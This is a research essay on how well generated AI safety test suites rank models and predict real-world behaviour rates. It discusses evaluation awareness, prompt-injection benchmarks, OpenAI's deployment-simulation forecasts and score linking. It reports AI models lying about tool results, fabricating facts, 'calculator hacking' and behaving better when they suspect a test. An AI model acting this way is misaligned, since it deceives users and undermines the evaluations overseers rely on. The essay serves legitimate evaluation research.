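The researchers reviewed all three sets by hand and removed mislabelled images, yet average accuracy still differed by 14 points across the sets. Accuracy varied by about as much among the convolutional networks they tested, excluding AlexNet, the oldest, and a few networks tuned to match it.

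Human reviewers may not notice differences that affect models. In a small experiment on CIFAR-10, people were about as accurate on the new images as on the old ones, even among the images that models misclassified most often. Reviewers could similarly find generated scenarios as realistic as human-written ones and miss that the generated ones are much more likely to elicit the behavior being tested.

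Newer models' scores dropped slightly less than older models' scores. Before this study, the usual explanation for such drops was that researchers had tuned their models to the original test images. If so, newer models should have dropped the most, since they came after more years of tuning. Recht and colleagues point out that tuning could still have lowered every model's score by the same amount, which would not affect the order.

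Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, made a much bigger change by building a dataset as large as ImageNet but deliberately very different from it. They trained well-known model designs on it from scratch, and the designs ranked exactly as they had on ImageNet. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), a study of what benchmark results can justify, counts six designs, and a random ordering of six would match only one time in 720.

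That result is less relevant to generated suites than it may seem. Salaudeen and Hardt trained new models for the new data, so they showed that better designs stay better after retraining. A generated safety suite tests finished models, whose training may have prepared them for one style of scenario and not another. Recht and colleagues' experiment is a closer comparison, and it suggests that a drop of 10 or more points does not by itself mean the generator is bad, because careful people can also cause a drop that large.

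### When models respond differently

To allow for models that respond differently to the same change, the formula needs a third term:

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = propensity + pull + interaction

The interaction is the extra effect a suite has on one particular model. Suppose model V shows a behaviour in 10% of rollouts on a human-written suite and model W shows it in 20%. A generated suite has a pull of 1 and relies heavily on appeals to sympathy, which affect V more than W.

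| | Human-written suite | Pull of 1, no interaction | Interaction of 0.5 for V | Interaction of 1.5 for V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model V | 10% | 23% | 33% | 58% |
| Model W | 20% | 40% | 40% | 40% |

V's propensity is 0.81 below W's. An interaction of 0.5 is too small to close that gap, but one of 1.5 puts V well ahead. In general, two models swap places when the lower-propensity model's interaction exceeds the other's by more than the gap between their propensities.

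This is why the order is harder to change when the models are widely spread. In the five-model example, an interaction of 0.25 would be enough to swap any two neighbours among A, B, C and D, but swapping D and E would take an interaction of about 2.2.

Gill and colleagues' two reading tests fit this rule in log-odds as well as in points, if F1 is treated as a rate. On DROP, where the order held, the five models' rises differ by 0.42 in log-odds and their original scores span 1.04. On CondaQA, where the order broke, the rises differ by 0.80 and the original scores span 0.61.

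If a model happens to be vulnerable to some scenarios and resistant to others, these effects partly cancel as the suite grows. When the effects are independent and have a standard deviation of 1, their average over 100 scenarios has a standard deviation of about 0.1. But if the generator writes every scenario in the same style, and that style affects one model more than the rest, the bias will be the same with 1,000 scenarios as with 100.

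### A generator that favours its own model

One such bias could arise when a model takes a test it wrote. It might do better because it knows the answers or because the wording is familiar. Maheshwari and colleagues measured this with a "bias factor", using the six models that both wrote and took their tests.

A model can't just be compared on its own test and on other models' tests, because some tests are easier for everyone. So they first calculate how far model *K* is ahead of the average on a test *D*:

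lead(*K*, *D*) = *K*'s score on *D* − the average score of all models on *D*

The bias factor is *K*'s lead on its own test minus its average lead on the tests that the other models wrote. Suppose *K* scores 0.80 on its own test, where the average score is 0.70, and leads by an average of 0.04 on the other models' tests. Its bias factor is 0.10 − 0.04 = 0.06, so its own test gives it an advantage of about 6 points.

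The formula slightly understates the advantage because *K*'s own score is part of the average. With six models, a 6-point boost to *K*'s score raises the average by 1 point, so the bias factor is 0.05 instead of 0.06.

Averaging each model's published values over the six datasets gives these results.

| Model | Average bias factor | Lowest and highest value |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +0.033 | −0.020 to +0.113 |
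| GPT-4o mini | +0.020 | −0.055 to +0.137 |
| Llama 3 70B | −0.016 | −0.074 to +0.012 |
| Llama 3 8B | −0.035 | −0.102 to +0.009 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | +0.016 | −0.012 to +0.058 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | +0.062 | +0.004 to +0.223 |

Maheshwari and colleagues conclude that smaller models generally favour their own data slightly more than larger ones do, except in the GPT family. But the average their table gives for Llama 3 70B, −0.095, is actually the sum of its six values, and the mean is −0.016. With that correction, the smaller Llama model is less biased towards its own data than the larger one, and only the Mixtral pair fits the conclusion.

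The evidence for any general bias is also weak. Of the 36 values, 22 are positive and 14 negative, and 26 are within 0.05 of zero, which could easily be noise with 200 test items. Mixtral 8x7B's average depends heavily on the tweet dataset and falls to 0.03 without it. A bias of 0.06 would still matter for a close comparison, because it could lift a score from 70% to 76%. That is an interaction of 0.31, larger than the gap between A and B.

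These tests had right answers. It's harder to predict whether a generator would make its own model look better or worse on a test of conduct, but the choice of generator does change what the suite contains. Gupta and colleagues had Bloom write 100 prompts about politics, then changed the model that generated them. GPT-5's prompts were largely neutral, while Grok 4's leaned towards the Democrats more than any other model's. If one chatbot tends to agree with left-leaning users and another with right-leaning ones, Grok 4's prompts would make the first look more politically biased than the second, and prompts with the opposite slant would reverse that order.

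### Floors and ceilings

When most models' rates are close to 0% or 100%, a suite can fail to reveal their order even without any interaction. If two models have true rates of 0.1% and 0.3%, there is a 67% chance that neither shows the behaviour in 100 rollouts each, in which case they tie.

If the pull rises by 5, the rates become 13% and 31%. These are useless as estimates of the original rates, but 100 rollouts will now almost always put the two models in the right order. This is a good argument for suites that provoke the behaviour on purpose, provided the provocation doesn't affect some models much more than others.

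Even strong attacks may fail to raise most models' rates above zero. In their comparison of agent-safety benchmarks, Li and colleagues used InjecAgent, which tests whether an agent obeys instructions that an attacker has hidden in the data it reads. They chose the version with stronger attacks because the ordinary one gave rates near zero for most models. Ten of the twelve models still had a rate of 0% in 50 cases, each with a 95% interval extending up to 7%.

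A rate near zero can also mean that a model was unable to carry out the harmful act. Li and colleagues borrow the phrase "security by incompetence" for agents that fail to complete an attack because they lack the skill. If a generated suite makes the task easier, the weaker models' rates may rise sharply while the stronger models' rates hardly change, since the stronger models could already do the task. The weakest model could then look like the safest one on a hard suite but not on an easy suite, even though it is equally willing to cause harm on both.

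### Where the judge draws the line

Moving the judge's threshold, which is 7 out of 10 in Bloom, changes every rate, and it can change the order too if the models' scores are distributed differently. Take 100 rollouts of two invented models:

| Judge's score | Model V | Model W |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 rollouts | 70 rollouts |
| 6 | 60 rollouts | none |
| 8 | 10 rollouts | 30 rollouts |

With a threshold of 7, V's rate is 10% and W's is 30%. Lowering the threshold to 6 reverses the order, because V's rate rises to 70% while W's stays at 30%. V often shows a mild form of the behaviour, while W shows a severe form or almost nothing, so which is worse depends on what the threshold is meant to capture. The order can't reverse if one model's rate is at least as high as the other's at every threshold. Publishing all the scores would let readers check this.

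An inconsistent judge has a similar effect. Gupta and colleagues had judge models score each of 50 transcripts five times. Claude Sonnet 4 almost never changed its scores, but GPT-5's varied considerably, especially for transcripts with high average scores. If a judge scores a 6 as a 7 one time in four, V's rate rises from 10% to 25%, while W's doesn't change because W has no borderline rollouts.

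These problems can reverse the order of models between a generated suite and its reference, even if both use the same judge and threshold. This can happen whenever the generated suite produces more borderline conversations with some models than with others.

### Models that notice the test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, varies a lot between models. Gupta and colleagues found that only four of their 16 models repeatedly showed it across the published Bloom suites: Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4. If models behave better when they notice a test, an artificial-looking suite is less effective at eliciting bad behavior from these four than from the rest.

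Suppose model V shows a behaviour in 30% of rollouts when it doesn't detect a test and 2% when it does. Model W never detects a test and shows the behaviour in 20% of rollouts. V's rate is higher than W's on a suite that V never detects as a test, but if V detects the test in half of the rollouts, its rate falls to 16% and it looks safer than W.

The evidence that this happens in Bloom is suggestive. In 150 rollouts with Sonnet 4.5, signs of awareness tended to appear where the behaviour didn't. Removing rollouts with strong signs of awareness, unrealistic scenarios or other flaws slightly raised the elicitation rate. This fits the idea that awareness suppresses the behaviour, but clumsy scenarios could also explain it, by both revealing the test and failing to elicit the behaviour. The filter can only detect awareness that the model expresses, so the full effect could be larger.

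Rank agreement depends on whether awareness differs between the two suites. If V recognises human-written scenarios as often as generated ones, its rate will be too low on both, and the two suites may produce the same misleading order.

### Small details in a scenario

A small detail in a scenario can change a rate a lot or hardly at all, depending on where the rate starts. If a detail adds 1 to the log-odds, a rate of 1% rises to 2.7%, while a rate of 40% rises to 64%.

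Gupta and colleagues found this kind of pattern when they ran each of 50 scenarios five times. Scores were consistent for scenarios that nearly always or almost never produced the behaviour, but varied widely between runs for those in the middle. They saw the same pattern when they wrote slight variations of ten scenarios instead of repeating them. Mid-range scenarios are therefore best for separating models but also most sensitive to wording, so a suite made of them needs many scenarios.

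Settings outside the scenario, such as how long a model thinks, can also shift rates. When Gupta and colleagues let Claude Sonnet 4 think for longer, it favoured itself less often, because it more often recognised the conflict of interest and declined to judge its own option. The largest drop came between medium and high effort. In their published suites, models had no extra thinking in the delusional sycophancy suite and a low level in the self-preservation suite. If thinking helps some models more than others, two suites with identical scenarios but different thinking settings could rank the models differently.

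In Bloom's test of self-preference, varying the evaluator's reasoning effort changed the order of the Claude models and had a particularly large effect on Sonnet 4. A setting that affected every model equally couldn't have changed the order, so the change must have come from differences in how the setting affected each model, from noise, or from both.

### Different risks under one name

The largest interactions may come from suites that share a label but measure different things. The four benchmarks that Li and colleagues compared all test the safety of agents. AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out a user's harmful request. AgentDojo and InjecAgent test prompt injection, which is an attack through hidden instructions. ODCV-Bench tests whether an agent breaks rules to meet performance targets. The table gives the rate of unsafe results for six of the twelve models.

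| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | 100% | 0% | 12% |
| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 100% | 0% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6% | 100% | 0% | 45% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 4% | 50% | 0% | 36% |
| Grok 4.20 | 74% | 40% | 2% | 67% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | – | 92% | 42% | 16% |

Grok 4.20 is the least safe model on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench but the safest on AgentDojo. Claude Opus 4.6 is the safest on ODCV-Bench but ties for the least safe on AgentDojo. Reversals like these explain the study's low Kendall's W of 0.10 (*p* = 0.94), which covers eleven of the twelve models because Llama 4 Maverick didn't complete AgentHarm.

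The exact value of W is probably not very meaningful, because without Llama 4 Maverick, InjecAgent distinguishes only Grok 4.20 from the other ten models, and does so by one successful attack in 50. Recomputing W from the published scores, with tied models sharing a rank, gives about 0.15, or 0.19 with the usual correction for ties. Both are still below the random average of 0.25, so the conclusion doesn't change.

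Li and colleagues interpret the result as consistent with four independent dimensions of safety. That seems reasonable for three of the benchmarks, because there is no obvious reason why a model that refuses criminal requests should also ignore hidden instructions. The rankings on AgentDojo and ODCV-Bench are negatively correlated, with a tau-b of −0.53, though this isn't significant after correction for six comparisons. Obedience might explain the negative correlation, since a model that follows every instruction it reads might follow both an attacker's orders and a company's rules.

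AgentDojo and InjecAgent are supposed to test the same risk, so a disagreement between them would be more worrying. The published scores give a tau-b of about −0.25, but ten models are tied at zero on InjecAgent, so every pair that isn't tied there includes Grok 4.20 or Llama 4 Maverick. Two models are too few to establish whether the benchmarks agree.

Agreement within AgentDojo is much higher. Li and colleagues compared the models' rankings across its five simulated workplaces, which include a bank and a travel service. Among the four workplaces with enough data, tau-b was between 0.76 and 0.92. The fifth had a tau-b of about 0.38 with the others, but only five models completed it. The order of the models therefore changed very little when the same kind of attack was moved from a bank to a travel service.

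Li and colleagues didn't compare generated suites with human-written ones, so their results don't show that generated suites rank models badly. But they show that the reference has to test the same risk as the generated suite. A generated suite on prompt injection would be expected to correlate weakly with AgentHarm, even if the suite were excellent. Sharing a category may not be enough. Li and colleagues classify benchmarks by where the pressure comes from, how realistic the environment is, which tools the agent has, how the scoring works, whether it counts single actions or wider patterns, and whether it also measures usefulness. A generated suite can differ from its reference on any of these and still be in the same category.

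The AgentDojo workplaces are a more useful guide than the W of 0.10 for a generated suite that keeps its reference's attack, tools and scoring and changes only the situations. A tau-b of about 0.8 would be a realistic target for such a suite if the models are as varied as these. A much lower figure would be a reason to check for floors, unequal awareness or a change in what the suite measures before attributing it to chance.

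## Can a test predict how often a behaviour occurs in real use?

A human-written suite is a sensible reference for ranking models as long as it tests the same risk, but it's a more doubtful one for rates. People who write safety tests usually choose scenarios for their difficulty, not for how often users bring them up, so the rates on their suites are poor guides to how often a behaviour occurs after release. A generated suite could match those rates exactly and still be useless for predicting rates in real use.

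Another option is to compare test results with real use. Williams and colleagues did this at OpenAI by replaying old conversations with a new model and comparing the results with the model's behaviour after its public release. Their forecasts were fairly close for most behaviours and very poor for a few.

### Difficult prompts and ordinary conversations

Error rates on a difficult test may not match those in ordinary use, even when the test uses real conversations. OpenAI tests each new model on "Challenging Prompts", which are hard cases chosen from real user conversations where earlier models misbehaved. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) warns that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic", meaning real use by customers.

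Williams and colleagues publish both kinds of rate for GPT-5.4. The last column divides the first rate by the second.

| Category | Unsafe replies to difficult prompts | Unsafe replies in real use, per 100,000 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 | 330 |
| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 | 1,230 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 | 61 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 | 150 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 2.9% | 15.9 | 180 |
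| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 | 0 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 4.6 | 0 |

The ratio of the failure rate on difficult prompts to the rate in real use ranges from 61 to 1,230 across categories, so a tester can't divide by a single number to get the real rate. In two other categories, the model passed every difficult prompt but still misbehaved in real use. The difficult prompts are better at predicting how the categories rank. Across all nine categories that have both rates, rho is 0.78, so the prompts give a rough idea of which problems are common.

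Tests that researchers build from scratch have the same limitation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test of deception in coding. OpenAI selected the tasks to elicit dishonesty and says it doesn't expect the rates to match those in production. Researchers can still use the test to compare two models.

For many behaviours, the rate in ordinary use is also what people care about. The blogger thezvi argues in *GPT-5.6*, a review of a later system card, that it matters little if a determined user can make a model produce a hateful statement, as long as such statements are rare in practice. This argument is much weaker for harms severe enough that even one case is unacceptable.

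### Replaying real conversations

Williams and colleagues call their method deployment simulation. They used people's conversations with GPT-5.2 to forecast how its successor, GPT-5.4, would behave.

1. They draw user messages at random from recent conversations, after automatically removing information that could identify the user. For each message, they keep the conversation up to that point, called the prefix, and discard the rest.
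2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. A judge model grades each reply for every behaviour on the list. The share of replies with a behaviour is the forecast of its rate.
5. After release, the same judge grades a sample of the new model's real conversations, and the researchers compare the two rates.

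The method doesn't need a person or a model to write scenarios. But it simulates only one reply, so it can't capture how a user would react to the new model or what the model would do next. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement.

They analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They tracked 20 categories of behaviour. Eleven cover content that a model shouldn't produce, such as harassment or help with self-harm. The other nine mostly cover misconduct towards the user, such as inventing a tool's results or falsely claiming to have finished a task.

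The sample of real use includes only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and it excludes business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and API traffic. GPT-5 Thinking judges both the forecast and the outcome, so if it is too strict, both rates could be too high and still agree. A good forecast therefore predicts how often this judge will flag a behaviour, which may differ from how often the behaviour occurs.

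The forecasts for GPT-5.4 are the strongest evidence, because those for earlier releases are retrospective. Williams and colleagues registered their first set on March 6, 2026, before the release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts, the ones they evaluate, on April 20, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

### Which way a rate will move

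It is easiest to forecast whether a behaviour will become more or less common with the new model, since this only requires ranking two models. Williams and colleagues compared simulation with the difficult prompts in 27 cases, covering three releases and the nine categories that have both. The real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 of these cases. Simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13, and the difficult prompts did so in 7.

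Simulation's lead of 12 to 7 depends heavily on one category. The difficult prompts on extremism produced no unsafe replies from any of the four models, so they predicted no change at any release, which the comparison counts as a miss each time. Without extremism, simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the difficult prompts in 7 of 10. If small changes are included, the totals without extremism are 17 and 16 out of 24, which is no real difference.

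The ties are still a weakness of the difficult prompts. Extremism was much rarer than most other categories in real use, but its rate rose more than fivefold from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4. A suite on which every model scores zero can't detect that increase. The result is better evidence against such suites than against difficult suites in general. Over all tracked categories, including those with no difficult prompts to compare, simulation correctly predicted 84% of the larger changes.

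### How close the rates come

The sizes of the errors are more informative than the pooled correlation of 0.91 between forecast and real rates, which is a weak test of accuracy. OpenAI's announcement of the method, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), reports a median multiplicative error of 1.5.

Rates often change little from one model to the next, so even a forecast with an error of 1.5 may not beat one that assumes no change. This table compares the two approaches on some of the GPT-5.4 categories. Rates are per 100,000 replies, and the last two columns give multiplicative errors.

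| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real | Error of the forecast | Error of assuming no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
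| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 | 3.2 |

Simulation very accurately predicted the rate of lying about tools, which tripled, but did very poorly on calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. The forecast for calculator hacking was one-sixth of GPT-5.2's real rate, but the behaviour became three times more common.

Across all 20 categories, the median error calculated from the published rates was about 1.5 for both simulation and assuming no change. Simulation came within a factor of two in 15 categories, compared with 13 for assuming no change. The largest error was 21 for simulation and about 5 for assuming no change.

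The registered test reached a similar verdict with a different score, the negative log-likelihood. For a forecast *p* and a real rate *q*, it is

−[*q* ln *p* + (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*)]

A lower score means the real outcome was less surprising given the forecast. Simulation scored lower than assuming no change in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The test gave *p* = 0.66, so there is no evidence of an overall gain.

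This score gives much more weight to common behaviours. A twofold error on a behaviour that occurs 300 times in 100,000 replies counts about a hundred times as much as the same error on one that occurs 3 times. The loss on fabricated facts almost exactly cancelled the large gain on lying about tools, and without fabricated facts the average would have favoured simulation. The method hasn't yet beaten the simplest possible forecast, though this evidence doesn't show that it's useless.

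Williams and colleagues point out that simulation was more accurate than a forecast of no change in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least 1.5 times, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. Some of this difference is expected, because a forecast of no change must be wrong by at least a factor of 1.5 in the first group and by less than that in the second. Nobody knows before the release which group a category will fall into. Still, simulation predicted a sudden increase in lying about tools, which a forecast of no change could never do.

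Williams and colleagues also tested whether scores on the difficult prompts could be used to predict real rates. For each category, they fitted a line relating three earlier models' scores to their real rates, both on logarithmic scales, and used it to predict GPT-5.4's rate. Simulation scored better than this method in 6 of 9 categories (*p* = 0.047). They don't treat this as confirmation, because they corrected an error in the fitted rates after seeing the outcomes. Three points are also very few for fitting a line. For non-violent wrongdoing, the line predicted 0.7 cases per 100,000, but the real rate was 11.4.

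### Where the errors come from

A replay can go wrong because the old conversations differ from those that people have with the new model, or because the simulated environment differs from the real one, for example when a search tool returns different results. To separate these two causes, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4.

a self-replay. The total error is then the product of two parts:

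forecast / real rate = (forecast / self-replay) × (self-replay / real rate)

The first part compares two simulations that differ only in their prefixes, so it measures the effect of using old conversations. The second compares the same model on the same kind of conversation inside and outside the simulation, so it measures the effect of the environment. The two errors can partly cancel. If old prefixes multiply a forecast by 1.5 and the environment halves it, the forecast is 0.75 times the real rate, a smaller error than the environment alone would cause.

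The environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one on calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was software that sampled replies differently from the live product, and they have since changed that software. This is encouraging because a developer can fix its software more easily than it can predict what users will ask next month.

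OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the newer environment's median error, measured by replaying GPT-5.5's own conversations, was 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misconduct. Several of the misconduct errors were too large to be noise. Because of the changes, OpenAI couldn't fairly compare the earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 with the model's real rates.

The same card predicts changes by comparing a simulation of the new model with a simulation of the old one. Any error the two simulations share cancels, as it does when a generated suite ranks two models, so the predicted change is more trustworthy than either predicted rate. From this comparison, OpenAI expected GPT-5.6 Sol to produce about 40% more disallowed sexual content than GPT-5.5, with the rate rising from 0.05% to 0.07%.

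Real rates also change over time. Williams and colleagues tracked each behaviour week by week and found that its rate typically varied more within one model's deployment than from one model to the next, although the biggest changes came with new models. OpenAI adjusts its system prompts and other settings after release, which may explain some of the variation within a deployment. A forecast that misses one fortnight's rate by a factor of 1.5 might be close to the rate a month later.

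The environment is hardest to reproduce when a model works as an agent, since it may call hundreds of tools and change files as it goes. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to forecast. Williams and colleagues instead had another language model simulate the tools' responses, and tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to the company's coding agent, Codex. A judge model compared a real run with a simulated one and had to pick the real one. At first it wrongly picked the simulated run 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the simulator could consult the original run, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only network services.

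Some evidence suggests that such simulations predict the direction of change for agents. In a simulation of internal use at OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol took seriously misaligned actions more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored the model's real internal use. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 Codex tasks and found about 53% fewer serious flags than for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI presents this as a signal about internal use, because outside customers give the agent different work.

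### Tests that look like tests

Another advantage of replayed conversations is that they don't look like tests. Williams and colleagues measured this on GPT-5.2 in three ways. They showed each complete transcript to a fresh copy of the model and asked whether it came from a test. They also searched the original model's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and for any reasoning about how it would be graded or monitored.

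| Material | Classified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Scheming suites | 99.99% | 26.8% | 62% |
| Reward-hacking suites | 100% | 1.2% | 76% |
| SWE-Bench | 100% | 0% | 29% |
| AIME | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

Scheming suites test whether a model secretly works against the people it serves. The other two traditional suites in the study, both private, scored 98.9% and 99.5% in the first column. The detector relied largely on obvious format cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called solution.py. The real conversations it mistook for tests were mostly from users trying out the model or wanting help with schoolwork.

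The detector recognised nearly all of the AIME questions as tests, even though people wrote them, and nearly all of SWE-Bench, even though it uses real software problems. A generated suite that reads exactly like a hand-written one may therefore be just as easy to recognise.

If a model behaves differently when it suspects a test, two suites could agree on a rate that is wrong for real use. Suppose a model shows a behaviour in 10% of rollouts when it doesn't suspect a test and 1% when it does. If it suspects a test in 90% of rollouts on both a hand-written and a generated suite, each gives a rate of 1.9%. In real use, where it suspects a test only 5% of the time, the rate is 9.6%, about five times as high.

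How often this happens in practice is much less certain. A model that recognises a test when asked may not notice it unprompted. On AIME, for example, the model almost never reasoned about oversight. The rate also varies a lot between suites. GPT-5.2 mentioned an alignment test in 44% of runs on one scheming test about sabotage, and in none on several others. A separate monitor judged that such thoughts influenced the model's decisions far more in alignment suites than in real conversations, but this doesn't show how often the tested behaviour would have occurred without them.

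Models can also suspect a test during replays. A reply under the forum version of the paper by Williams and colleagues suggests that this starts when a tool fails or a file changes unexpectedly, in both real and replayed conversations. It may also be possible to write tests that models can't recognise. Igor Ivanov, who designs tests for scheming, says in another forum discussion that he made his tests indistinguishable from production data.

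### A public substitute for private conversations

Outsiders can't repeat OpenAI's main experiment, because only OpenAI has the conversations. That is probably one reason independent replications seem to be lacking. Williams and colleagues therefore tried replaying 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public dataset. Its creators gave people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024 in return for permission to publish the chats.

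The average multiplicative error was 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private conversations. Predictions based on WildChat of which of two models would do better on a behaviour were right 63.9% of the time, which is better than chance (*p* = 0.0025) but corresponds to a Kendall's tau of only about 0.28. An outside auditor could use WildChat to tell a common problem from a rare one, but should be cautious about using it to choose between two similar models.

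Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five OpenAI models. They ranked the models separately for each behaviour, and the average rho between the WildChat and real-use rankings was 0.57 over 18 behaviours. 95% of the rate forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Errors were about 37 times larger for six behaviours connected with agents' work, such as lying about tools, than for the rest. The larger errors aren't surprising, since most of the WildChat conversations they replayed had no more than two user messages, and some were just a single greeting.

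They also made one of the few comparisons between a generated suite and something close to ordinary use. They replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts with 15 models from four companies and asked GPT-5.4 Thinking whether each reply contained anything misaligned. Eleven of those models also had published scores from Petri, the tool that generates conversations to provoke serious misconduct. The two rankings of these eleven models had a rho of 0.97 and ordered 53 of the 55 pairs the same way.

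That is strong rank agreement for two such different tests, though the study inferred some of the model names in the Petri results from release dates. The judge was also an OpenAI model, and it might have favoured other OpenAI models. The rank agreement is not evidence of rate agreement, because the share of ordinary replies with any fault and a Petri score measure different things.

Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations. WildChat may pick up a general tendency that also governs serious misconduct. Or Petri's overall score may mostly reflect ordinary faults, such as inventing facts or following instructions too readily, in which case neither ranking is good evidence about serious misconduct. They don't know which explanation is right. Comparing the rankings on Petri's most serious behaviours alone would help to decide between them.

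### Behaviours too rare to sample

Real use is a poor reference for very rare behaviours. If a behaviour has a true rate *p*, the chance that it never appears in *N* independent replies is (1 − *p*)^*N*. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*N*, so finding no cases in 100,000 replies only rules out rates above about 3 in 100,000, with 95% confidence. OpenAI doesn't expect its simulations to measure anything rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages.

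Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of a million conversations would have less than a 10% chance of including one case. A service with 100 million conversations a day would have about ten cases daily.

The search for new kinds of misbehaviour has a similar limit. Williams and colleagues had about 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations, so they could hope to rule out new behaviours with a rate above roughly 3 in 100,000, and they found none. This assumes that their audit always catches a behaviour that appears at least ten times. The main evidence for that is that the audit would have caught calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release, but that behaviour was fairly common and they already knew about it.

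They suggest sampling more heavily from conversations that are likely to go wrong, then correcting the rate for the oversampling. This could make rare failures easier to measure if the old conversations contain the situations that cause them. If a new model can do something that no earlier model could, few users will have asked for it yet, so replaying more old conversations won't help. Testers have to invent those situations, and the rates will again depend on which ones they choose.

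## Can a generated suite's rates be corrected with a small human-written sample?

If a generated suite's rates are wrong in a systematic way, a tester can learn the pattern and correct for it. This requires human-written scenarios, though perhaps far fewer than a full suite. The tester can compare the two suites' rates for models tested on both, change the mix of scenarios, or compare individual human-written scenarios with generated versions of them. All three methods correct towards the human-written suite, so a corrected rate is no better a guide to real use than that suite is.

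### Linking through anchor models

Anchor models are models that have taken both suites. Linking uses them to convert rates on one suite into rates on the other.

1. Convert each anchor's two rates to log-odds, the scale on which a more provocative suite can shift every model by the same amount.
2. Fit a line through the anchors: reference log-odds = *a* + *b* × generated log-odds.
3. Run a new model on the generated suite only, put its log-odds into the formula, and convert the result back to a rate.

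For suite X, the invented suite with the right order and inflated rates, the fitted line has *a* = −2.00 and *b* = 1.01, so the correction is nearly the same as subtracting 2 from each model's log-odds. Testing a line on the models used to fit it makes it look too accurate. A fairer test is to leave one model out, fit the line to the other four, and predict the missing model's rate. This table gives the results for suite X and for suite Y, which has nearly the right rates but the wrong order.

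| Model left out | Human-written suite | Predicted from suite X | Predicted from suite Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 4.1% | 8.2% |
| B | 5% | 4.9% | 6.6% |
| C | 6% | 5.9% | 5.0% |
| D | 7% | 7.0% | 3.3% |
| E | 40% | 41% | 0.5% |

Linking corrects suite X's rates almost perfectly, leaving only small rounding errors. It makes suite Y's rates less accurate. When E is among the anchors, the line rises and so preserves suite Y's order of the models, which leaves A too high and D too low. When E is left out, the line falls, because suite Y reverses the order of the other four models, and it puts E at 0.5% instead of 40%.

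Linking assumes that all models respond to the change of suite in the same way, apart from differences the line can capture. Even if they do, a few anchors give only a rough correction. With 100 rollouts per model on each suite, the average shift across the five models has a standard error of about 0.21 in log-odds. This error alone gives a corrected rate of 5% a 95% interval of about 3.4% to 7.4%.

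Williams and colleagues fitted a link of this kind, a line that predicts real rates from scores on difficult prompts. For extremism, every anchor had scored zero on those prompts, so there was no variation to fit the line to. It predicted 0.1 cases per 100,000 replies, when the real rate was 4.6.

### What exam boards require

Exam boards have a similar problem when they replace one version of a test with another. *Scaling, Equating, and Linking* (Moses, 2025) describes several ways to collect the data. In the single-group design, the same people take both tests, as anchor models do. In another design, two groups take different tests that share a set of questions called an anchor test, so "anchor" there refers to common questions rather than common test takers.

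Linking is the general term for relating scores on two tests. Equating is stricter, because it's meant to make the scores interchangeable. Holland and Dorans (2006), in *Linking and Equating*, set out five requirements for it:

- Both tests measure the same thing.
- Both are equally reliable.
- Converting a score to the other test and back returns the original score.
- It makes no difference to a test taker which test they take.
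- The conversion is the same for every population of test takers.

A high correlation isn't enough to meet any of these requirements. Suite Y's rates correlate with the reference at 0.99, but linking still fails. An ordinary regression line also fails the third requirement unless the fit is perfect, because the line that predicts human-written rates from generated ones isn't the inverse of the line that predicts generated rates from human-written ones.

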